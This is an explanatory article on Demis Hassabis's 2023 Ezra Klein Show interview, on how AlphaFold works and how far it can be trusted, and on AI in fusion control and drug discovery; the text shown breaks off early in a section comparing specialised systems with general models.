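# Demis Hassabis on AI and science: the Ezra Klein Show interview of July 2023

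## What was the interview about, and why did it matter in 2023?

*The Ezra Klein Show* is an interview podcast from the opinion section of the New York Times. On 11 July 2023 its host, the journalist Ezra Klein, released an 88-minute conversation with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. (Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that he gave up that title in August 2026 to become the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.)

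Klein's argument is in the title of the New York Times episode, *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity’s Hardest Problems. It Already Has*. The second half refers to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In the episode's description, Klein starts with chatbots, which had drawn huge amounts of attention and money since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Developers train them on human writing, and he finds the results funny, eerie and at times dangerous. He then asks whether developers could build AI to solve some of humanity's hardest problems instead of building it to imitate people. AlphaFold is his main example, and he briefly mentions DeepMind's nuclear fusion work and its drug-discovery offshoot, Isomorphic Labs. He writes that he invited Hassabis to explain how AlphaFold works, which other problems similar systems could solve, and what a different path for AI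 might look like.

The account given here rests on that description and on other interviews, essays and reporting, not on the episode's transcript.

The New York Times lists two readings with the episode: "The Curse of Recursion", a paper on what happens to models trained on other models' output, and a TIME profile of Hassabis. One listener wrote in MacSparky's *Specific vs. General Artificial Intelligence* that he enjoyed the conversation because it focused on AI for particular problems. He thought such systems were the best path for now, because they stay confined to their problem while people work out what AI means for everything else. Klein held much the same view. Hassabis's position was more complicated, and his career explains much of it.

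### From games to proteins

Hassabis came to AI through games. Born in London in 1976, he reached master standard at chess at 13, and at 17 he co-designed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold several million copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he founded his own studio, whose first game tried to simulate an entire fictional country. The team had to scale it back, the reviews were lukewarm, and the studio closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, hoping to find ideas for new algorithms in the brain. In one widely noticed paper, he and his co-authors showed that patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on, also could not imagine themselves in new experiences.

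Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, a fellow researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend he knew through family. Their motto was to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else". In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis recalled that many people at the time thought of general AI as science fiction. In The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), an interview published one day before Klein's, he told Nilay Patel that the founders disagreed because two techniques looked ready to him and the hardware to run them was arriving.

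The first technique was deep learning. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units to find patterns in data. The second was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for the outcomes they want, such as a won game, and the system learns by trial and error which actions produce them. Hassabis told The Verge that DeepMind's speciality was combining the two, so that a system could make plans and act on them as well as recognise patterns.

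Games suited this work because a program can play as many rounds as its developers like, which makes data easy to generate, and the developers can tell at once from the score whether a change has helped. By the end of 2013, DeepMind had a program that played Atari video games at a superhuman level using only the pixels on the screen as input.

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. He said he did so because the research was going to need far more computing power, and Google had the most. According to Fortune, he turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. Under the agreement, DeepMind was to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Such a system could take on a wide range of mental tasks without its makers redesigning it for each one. He also wanted to use AI to speed up scientific discovery,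 which he called one of his personal passions.

The turn to science followed a victory at Go, an ancient board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) date the change of direction to that match, and in particular to AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which became famous for its creativity. They felt that the methods were now good enough for open problems in science, and protein folding stood at the top of their list. (James Manyika is a senior executive at Google.)

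AlphaGo and AlphaFold are specialised systems that each handle one kind of problem. AlphaFold, for example, cannot play Go. A general model is a single AI system meant to handle many kinds of task. The familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of text. People write about nearly everything they do, so a network that becomes good at continuing text can also draft a letter, summarise a web page or produce working computer code.

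Protein predictions are also easier to check than a chatbot's writing, because a biologist can compare a predicted structure with one measured in a laboratory. A chatbot's essay may read well and still be false, which mattered a great deal to Klein.

### ChatGPT and the merger

Hassabis admitted that the success of ChatGPT had surprised him. He told The Verge that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, all had large language models of roughly equal ability, but that nobody had foreseen the public's appetite for them. Patel suggested this was because earlier AI showpieces did things hardly anyone could do, such as beating a Go champion, whereas a chatbot did things that ordinary people do every day, perhaps not very well, so they could judge it. Hassabis agreed. He still thought AlphaFold had done more unequivocal good than any other AI so far, though he granted that he was biased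 and that the average person does not know what a protein is.

Google had two AI groups until April 2023. DeepMind was a separate company within Alphabet and worked on games and science. Google Brain was part of Google, worked more closely with its products, and did much of the research on language models. The two had become rivals, according to The Next Web. On 20 April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described this as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress, and Hassabis likewise wrote to his staff about speed and simpler decisions.

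Patel suggested to Hassabis that Google had reacted after OpenAI released ChatGPT and Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine. Hassabis accepted the order of events but called the connection indirect. He said AI systems had been maturing for two or three years and were ready to leave the laboratory. The work had entered an engineering phase that required enormous resources, he said, so even a company of Google's size had to choose which projects to back. He also denied that Pichai had simply handed him the job, and described a long discussion among the heads of the groups. His account may be true, but it is also what one would expect the head of a newly merged unit to tell a journalist. Fortune (2026) later reported that he acknowledged 2023 as a wake-up call, and outsiders who thought Google was reacting to its rivals were probably close to right.

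Klein wanted to discuss an alternative to the chatbot race, so Hassabis was in one way an odd choice of guest. Hassabis was best known for a scientific system, but he had been running Google's effort to win the race for nearly three months. The new unit's main project was Gemini, a family of general models that would handle images as well as text.

Hassabis saw general and specialised AI models as complementary. He expected general models to use specialised ones, which researchers call tool use. If a user asks a chatbot to fold a protein, for example, the language model identifies the type of request, passes it to a system like AlphaFold, and describes the resulting structure in plain language. To the user, this looks like one AI. Hassabis compared the central model to a switch statement, the part of a computer program that sends each case to the code written for it.

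He thought that both this arrangement and building products were steps toward AGI. A really useful assistant would need to plan, reason and remember, which the chatbots of 2023 did poorly. AGI would need the same abilities, so product work and research could help each other. This argument was convenient for a scientist whose employer had just asked him for products, though that does not make it wrong. If it holds, Klein's question has less force, because money spent on chatbots also pays for some of the work needed to build scientific AI. But Klein's complaint was about money, and the argument does not show that the money would reach the scientific problems.

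### What Klein wanted governments to do

Klein set out his own position on 24 July 2023, thirteen days after the Hassabis episode, in *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast on large global problems. He started from the premise that the market decides which kinds of AI exist. Chatbots had an obvious route to profit because a company could plug them into a search engine. AlphaFold had solved a famous problem in biology, but as far as he knew nobody had paid DeepMind for it, although he allowed that the company may have gained indirectly and that it hoped to earn something through Isomorphic.

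He proposed public funding as the remedy. A government could offer prizes, such as a billion dollars for an AI that solves a scientific problem on the scale of protein folding. It could also pay for research, much of it on safety, and build models for public purposes that have no business model. He compared this to the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, which made clean energy more profitable. Most AI companies could not afford such sums, which was why DeepMind had needed Google, but he thought a national budget could cover them.

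Klein's second reason for preferring specialised systems was that he thought chatbots were ideally suited to producing "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech without regard to whether it is true. He had once asked a chatbot for a college application essay about a childhood car accident. It wrote an excellent one that included martial arts and volunteer work at a hospital, none of which had happened. He argued that a flood of such material would do harm even if nobody meant to deceive. Wiblin added that a system that only predicts how proteins fold is also less frightening, because its abilities are too narrow for it to act much on its own.

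Klein preferred specialised systems partly because he doubted that AGI would arrive soon. He knew the objection that if it did, it would outdo every specialised system and make the years spent on them look like a waste. Someone who expected AGI within a few years could accept the rest of his argument and still put the money into general models.

On safety, Klein wanted rules that required companies to meet a standard before releasing a product. He thought a demand for better products could win in American politics, and would slow companies down anyway, while a bare demand to slow down because AI might kill everyone could not. His example was interpretability, the ability to see how a system arrives at its outputs. Nobody knew how to provide it for the major models, so a law requiring it would in effect have kept them off the market until somebody did. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority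 leader, had included explainability in his proposed AI framework even though people had told him it might be impossible. Klein conceded that it might be, but still wanted it included. According to the summary that 80,000 Hours posted with *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI*, the purpose was to slow releases while businesses worked out how their own products function.

Legal liability would also push companies to test their models thoroughly before release by attacking them, because a court might later ask to see the results. Klein suggested holding a model's maker responsible for harms that it could reasonably have predicted or tested for. He said a microwave manufacturer is not to blame if someone uses the oven as a club, but is to blame if it explodes when a four-year-old presses all the buttons.

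He had less faith in other proposals. He thought licences for training large models would favour the companies that could afford the lawyers. An international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy seemed unlikely to him, because most people saw AI as a consumer product. He worried that outside audits would give people false confidence that models were safe, since he thought nobody, including the auditors, understood the models well enough.

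That last doubt also applies to Klein's own proposal, since an official who cannot audit a model will struggle to tell whether its maker has really explained it. But his rule would put the burden of proof on the company, which could not release a model until it showed how the model worked. It was unclear whether Congress would ever pass such a rule. Klein expected it to act only after something had gone visibly wrong, and he told 80,000 Hours that policy never keeps ahead of exponential progress.

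## How does AlphaFold work, and what can it not do?

Klein's hope for a different kind of AI rests largely on AlphaFold, so this section explains what the system does and how far biologists can rely on it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does because other molecules have to fit against it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, give the example of an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself. Structural biologists first reported the enzyme's shape in 1989. Researchers then designed molecules to fit into its binding site and block it, and in 1995 saquinavir became the first approved drug of this type.

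Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence of amino acids from DNA, but measuring its shape is slow and expensive. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists therefore have sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins but measured structures for only about 130,000. Scientists had been trying for half a century to work out the shape from the sequence instead, which is called protein structure prediction.

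A computer cannot predict a protein's shape by checking every possibility. If a small protein has 100 amino acids and each can take just three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible arrangements. Checking ten trillion per second would take roughly 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal made this kind of argument in 1969. Hassabis put the figure for an average protein at 10³⁰⁰ in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika. The number depends on the assumptions, but under any plausible ones there are too many arrangements to search. Real proteins often fold in less than a second, so they cannot fold by random search. Hassabis's approach was to train a neural network to learn which arrangements are plausible, so that nearly all the others could be skipped.

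### From sequence to shape

Some researchers had tried to simulate the physical forces between atoms, but the calculations become unmanageable even for proteins of moderate size. Others had looked for clues in evolution. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2, the version behind the 2020 breakthrough, draws on both approaches. It takes its main evidence from evolution, and its designers built some knowledge of geometry into the network.

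The program begins by searching databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species. One database that DeepMind used covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The program then lines up the related sequences in a table, with a row for each and a column for each position in the chain.

A strong tendency for two columns to change together suggests that the amino acids at those positions touch in the folded protein, even if they lie far apart along the chain. Suppose amino acids 20 and 85 touch, and a mutation makes number 20 bulkier. The protein may stop working unless number 85 becomes smaller, so the species that survive will tend to show matched changes at the two positions. Researchers had begun using such statistics before AlphaFold, by about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the field.

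AlphaFold's neural network works on two tables of numbers. One represents the aligned sequences, and the other represents how each pair of amino acids is likely to sit relative to each other. In each of its 48 blocks of layers, the network uses the sequence table to update the pair table and uses the pair table to guide how it processes the sequences, so evidence that two amino acids touch can help it find further evidence.

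The pair table also has to make geometric sense. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart. So the designers made the network update its entry for each pair using the triangles that the pair forms with other amino acids. This does not guarantee a consistent set of distances, but it pushes the network towards one.

The next part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts and turns them in steps. It can break the chain, so it can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone. A conventional physics program then repairs any impossible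 bonds, which makes the structure tidier but no more accurate.

The network then feeds its output back in and refines the result. To track this, Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures for each of several proteins. The network found the right shape for one fairly easy protein within the first few layers, but it kept rearranging the pieces of a difficult one, from the virus that causes Covid-19, through nearly all of its layers. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a single graphics chip, not counting the database search.

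DeepMind trained the network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been filling since the 1970s. Training adjusted the network to bring its predicted atom positions closer to the measured ones. The team also hid parts of the sequence table and trained the network to fill them in, a technique borrowed from language AI, so Klein's two kinds of AI share more techniques than his contrast suggests.

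### The blind test of 2020

Predicting a structure that is already public proves little, since the program may have seen it in training. The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a competition held every two years since 1994, avoids this problem by using proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not released, or are still measuring. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically get three weeks to return their predictions, and the organisers pick targets that are harder than a random new structure.

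At the fourteenth round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error in placing the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold's typical error was less than the width of an atom. These medians cover 87 protein domains, which are compact sections of a protein, and leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms.

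The size of the improvement in scores surprised people more than the victory. According to Hill and Stein, winning teams had rarely averaged more than 40 on CASP's scale of 0 to 100 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, about the level assessors treated as equal to experiment. Entries were judged anonymously. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that one assessor, Nick Grishin, concluded the unknown group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow".

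A system can score well in a competition because it happens to suit the targets, so Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on structures released after its training data ended. The median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains with no close match in the training set. That is higher than at CASP14, partly because the test used whole chains, so mistakes in how two domains fit together also counted.

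### Why did it gain from its own predictions?

The Protein Data Bank was small by the standards of deep learning, so DeepMind supplemented it by self-distillation, which means adding a model's own most confident predictions to its training data. The team trained a first network on measured structures, used it to predict shapes for 355,993 sequences, and filtered the results by confidence. Then they trained a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the predictions and 25% from the measured structures. The new network was considerably more accurate.

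"The Curse of Recursion", one of the readings for Klein's episode, seems to predict the opposite. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the argument again in Nature (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a decline over generations of models, each trained on the output of the last. Rare things disappear first. If a phrase occurs once in a million sentences and a model generates half a million, the phrase will probably be missing, and the next model cannot learn it. Errors also build up. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small language model on its predecessor's text, and by the fifth generation a prompt about medieval church builders produced text about translation into more than 100 languages.

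AlphaFold's designers did not repeat the cycle. They made one new generation from one old one, and they kept the measured structures. Keeping the real data matters a good deal. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested a model closer to AlphaFold's subject, one that generates the shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight rounds, its error rose when synthetic data replaced the real data and stayed roughly level when synthetic data was added to the real data. This protection is incomplete, because the error of their image models still rose slowly.

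Keeping real data explains why AlphaFold did not get worse, but explaining why it got better requires looking at the filter. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) starts from the observation that telling good examples from bad is easier than producing good ones, and its experiments show that even an imperfect checker can prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that filtering can improve a model at first. But over many rounds the model drifts towards the checker's standard, so a biased checker eventually stops the gains or reverses them.

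Those results apply only loosely to AlphaFold, because Yi and colleagues studied an outside checker, while AlphaFold's predictions were filtered using its own confidence score. Still, DeepMind had trained that score against measured structures, so the filter carried some information from experiments. AlphaFold's second network was also trained on real amino acid sequences paired with predicted structures, whereas a chatbot trained on chatbot essays learns only from machine output.

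The second network also had a harder task, because it had to match the first network's predictions using thinned-out versions of the tables of related sequences that the first had used in full. It could therefore learn to reach a good answer from weaker evidence. This probably explains much of the improvement, although the published gain is for the whole procedure and does not separate the causes.

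DeepMind measured the benefit on the CASP14 proteins and on other experimental structures from after the training cut-off. The new network's agreement with the old one would have been weak evidence of a benefit.

### How far can a biologist trust a prediction?

AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, its own estimate of how accurate that part of the structure is. Biologists treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and one between 70 and 90 as moderate to high. They should not rely on the details of parts that score below 70.

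A biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind to a protein can look up the protein's structure in the AlphaFold database, which colours each part by its confidence score. She should check the scores around the binding site, because a structure with a high average score can still contain a low-scoring loop. If the site lies between two domains, she also needs a separate chart showing the confidence in their relative positions, because AlphaFold can predict each domain correctly but get the angle between them wrong.

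Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested how reliable the scores are. They compared predictions with crystal structures that other researchers had deposited over six months in 2021 and 2022. As a baseline, they also compared pairs of structures of the same protein taken from different kinds of crystal.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Positions off by more than 2 ångströms |
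|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Pairs of crystal structures | 0.3 | 5% |

The score works as a ranking, but one in ten of the positions in the top band was off by more than 2 ångströms, twice the rate for pairs of real crystals. An error of about an ångström hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, though it can ruin an attempt to work out how a drug sits in its binding site.

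The predictions were less accurate for side chains, which often do the binding. Among positions with a score of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed clearly from the deposited structure, and 7% of all side chains at these positions were incompatible with the X-ray data. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Because the deposited structures might have been wrong, Terwilliger and colleagues compared both the predictions and the deposited structures with maps of the X-ray data that they had made without using the deposited structures. The deposited structures matched much better. The team advised treating a prediction as an exceptionally useful hypothesis and confirming the details by experiment.

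Their sample was also easier for AlphaFold than human proteins are overall. In it, 86% of amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins, where 42% score below 70. Many of those low scores probably mark disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. A low score can therefore be informative, but the structure AlphaFold draws for such a region is unreliable.

### Movement, mutations and missing partners

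An AlphaFold 2 prediction, however accurate, shows a protein in one fixed shape. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one of them. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*, a 2025 review, adds that it sometimes makes proteins look too rigid, because most of its training examples were crystal structures. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out drugs, metal ions and chemical modifications, any of which can change a protein's shape.

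AlphaFold may predict almost the same shape for a healthy protein and for a mutant that falls apart in the cell. It relies on what a whole family of sequences has in common, and one changed amino acid barely alters that evidence. Biologists who study mutations therefore often feed AlphaFold's structures into other programs. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) mentions two of them, FoldX and Missense3D. Because AlphaFold relies on families, it is also substantially less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, when the table of related sequences has fewer than about 30 entries.

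Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with many of the molecules missing from earlier predictions, including DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. It replaces the old structure module with a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. According to *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction*, a 2025 review, AlphaFold 3 beats traditional programs at placing small molecules and is notably better than its predecessor at matching antibodies to their targets.

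AlphaFold 3 did not solve the problem of predicting how proteins move. *Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases*, published in June 2026, reports that the model still has difficulty with disordered regions and with proteins that take several shapes, and that it occasionally produces plausible structures that do not exist. Hassabis describes it as a model of pairwise interactions, which are much simpler than the crowded inside of a cell.

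Newer systems have since surpassed AlphaFold in some respects. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs said its drug-design system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open model that predicts the structures of proteins and their complexes. It builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, in the belief that such a model will learn the rules of folding. Biohub also used its models to design new proteins that bound their targets in laboratory tests. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that the accompanying atlas of predictions vastly enlarged the known protein universe.

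### What changed in the laboratory

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released about 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021. A year later, they expanded the database to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein then known to science. In 2024, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. Hill and Stein call the award unusually early.

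Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* that the website had drawn about 4.5 million users by late 2025. Tsitsa and colleagues found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures no longer matched the sequence records of June 2025. Bertoni and colleagues updated the database to match those records. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions.

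Heavy use does not prove that research has improved. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a structural biology baseline. Their papers were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but they published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, which Innovation Growth Lab describes as an independent assessment. The larger problem is that these findings are associations. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but ambitious laboratories may still have adopted the tool sooner.

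The economists Hill and Stein counted all the structures that biologists deposited and found almost no change in the overall rate, so AlphaFold has neither replaced experimenters nor greatly increased the number of structures they measure. But it has changed how they work. Crystallographers can interpret their X-ray data more easily if they start from a similar known structure, and a prediction can now serve as that starting point. By early 2024, more than half of the crystal structures solved this way for proteins with no similar measured structure started from an AlphaFold prediction.

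To measure the wider effect, they compared proteins that already had a measured structure in 2021 with proteins that did not. Biologists learned little new from AlphaFold about the first group but a great deal about the second, and basic research on the second group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the first. In one example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew from work on zebrafish that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. Using AlphaFold, the team found that a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, might be part of a group of three proteins responsible for this recognition, and experiments then supported the idea.

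This is better evidence than a citation count because it compares proteins with one another rather than AlphaFold enthusiasts with other researchers. But Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early drug research on the newly revealed proteins through 2024. Their data were noisy and left out most of what drug companies keep private, so they may have missed some effect. They suspect that biologists must learn what these proteins do before anyone can sensibly target them with drugs.

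## Could AI speed up science in general, as Hassabis hopes?

AlphaFold sped up one part of biology, and Hassabis hopes AI will do the same for science as a whole. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan. The first step was to solve intelligence, meaning build AGI, and the second was to use it to solve everything else, mainly the big questions of science and medicine. He said more of those questions fascinated him than anyone could tackle in a lifetime, so he chose to build a tool to help the experts in every field. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis wants to apply AGI to physics first.

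AlphaFold belongs to step two, but DeepMind built it without first achieving AGI. Hassabis's hope could therefore come true in two ways. Researchers could build many more specialised systems like AlphaFold, or general models could become good enough to do research in any field.

Hassabis has a theoretical reason to expect wide success. In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he argued that natural things have structure because some process selected them. Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and only stable orbits lasted. A neural network can learn that structure and use it to skip most of the possibilities. He allowed that this might fail for abstract problems such as factoring very large numbers, where there may be no pattern to learn. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, might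 also be too hard. Hassabis presents this as a conjecture. Even if he is right, a network still needs data that reveal the pattern before it can learn it.

### What makes a problem suitable?

In his published conversation with Manyika, Hassabis names three features he looks for in a problem. It should have a space of possible answers too large to search one by one. It should have a clear objective, so that a program can compare answers. And there should be enough data to learn what the space looks like, or a simulator that can generate more, ideally both. Among the problems that qualify, he prefers those whose solution would open up new branches of research.

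Protein structure prediction has the first feature. For the objective, Hassabis mentions free energy, which a protein tends to minimise as it settles into a stable shape. In practice, DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly to match measured structures, so it had a clear target without needing a full physical theory of folding. The data were the weak point. Hassabis counts about 150,000 known structures and calls that just about enough, and DeepMind still had to add the model's own predictions to the training data.

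AlphaFold also had an advantage that is not on Hassabis's list. Biologists had spent decades building a public archive and a blind competition, so DeepMind could find out quickly whether its predictions were right. Few fields have anything similar. Hassabis gave these accounts of his criteria years after AlphaFold succeeded, so better tests of the criteria are fusion and drug design, the two extensions named in the description of Klein's episode.

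### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold the fuel, an extremely hot plasma of charged particles, away from its walls. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. Engineers usually combine several controllers that rely on a running estimate of the plasma's shape, and controlling a new shape can require a lot of new design work.

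In 2022, Degrave and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published an alternative in Nature, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a single neural network to read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages on all 19 control coils of the centre's tokamak, TCV. They trained it in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma's position, current and shape close to their targets, then ran it on the real machine without further training. The network held the plasma in several shapes, including some that physicists are considering for future reactors, and kept two separate droplets of plasma in the vessel at once.

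This problem met all three criteria, with a simulator providing the training data that AlphaFold got from an archive. But the first controllers were less accurate than the researchers wanted, left a persistent error and took a long time to learn each new task. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Google DeepMind and the Lausanne team changed the network and the training procedure to reduce all three flaws, and experiments on TCV confirmed the improvements.

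The method has since spread. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes controllers that reached their targets on a mid-size American tokamak from the first run, without extra tuning. The controllers' performance seemed to depend heavily on how well the simulator reproduced changes in plasma properties such as temperature. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related work on machines in China and South Korea. Everyday use is taking longer. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a newer neural controller, but leaves routine operation to future work.

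Hassabis used his criteria to find a part of fusion that AI could help with, but that does not make all of fusion suitable. A power station also needs materials that survive the heat and radiation, and must produce more energy than it consumes. Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his laboratory had worked on plasma containment with Commonwealth Fusion, a company developing reactors, and that AI might later help with reactor design. People would still have to build and test the reactor.

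### From a protein's shape to a medicine

A drug usually works by binding to a protein and changing what it does. Researchers first have to choose a protein that matters in the disease, which they can't do from its shape alone. Then they have to find a place on it where a molecule could bind, and a molecule that binds there strongly without binding to much else. The molecule must not be toxic, and the body must absorb it, carry it to the right tissue and not break it down too soon. In remarks at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, which the institute published in *FIRESIDE CHAT*, Hassabis called protein structure an important but small component of this process and said that some of the other parts were in some ways more complicated.

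Isomorphic Labs is trying to build models for those other parts. In *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), a discussion at the Royal Society in London, Hassabis spoke of half a dozen more systems like AlphaFold, for toxicity among other things. He put the number of possible drug compounds at 10⁵⁰.

Isomorphic Labs' design engine, announced in February 2026, combines several such models. The company reports that the engine places small molecules more accurately than AlphaFold 3, and that it predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods, in a fraction of the time. It can find new binding sites from a protein's sequence alone, including some that stay hidden until a drug molecule opens them. On 334 difficult pairings of antibodies with their targets, it made high-accuracy predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3.

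These results cover steps that a laboratory can check fairly quickly, but researchers have to run clinical trials to find out whether a drug helps patients. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a large population. Isomorphic has not reached phase 1. In January 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* quoted Hassabis as hoping for trials by the end of that year. In February 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the company hoped to begin by the end of 2026. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. It described its results as preclinical and its first programmes as still on the way to trials, so nobody yet knows whether its molecules work in people.

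Other companies have gone further, with mixed results. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI drugs have reached trials, but those that have tended to do better in phase 1 than conventional drugs. This advantage may not last, because AI can help chemists make a safer, better-behaved molecule that still targets the wrong protein, and that mistake would show up only in later tests. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the candidate did not get beyond an early trial.

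Insilico Medicine has had a more encouraging result. In a phase 2 trial that Nature Medicine published in 2025, the company tested its drug rentosertib on patients with a disease that scars the lungs. Those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, and its main purpose was to test safety.

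Drug design only partly meets Hassabis's criteria for a problem suited to AI. The space of molecules is vast, and binding strength gives a program a clear objective. Curing the patient is also a clear objective, but no program can calculate whether a molecule will do so, and the data that would help are slow and expensive to collect.

### Specialised systems or general models?

In mathematics, general models have progressed much faster than Klein's doubts about AGI suggested. In 2024, AlphaProof, a DeepMind system built for mathematical proof, reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, Deep Think, a version of Google's general model Gemini, reached gold-medal standard.

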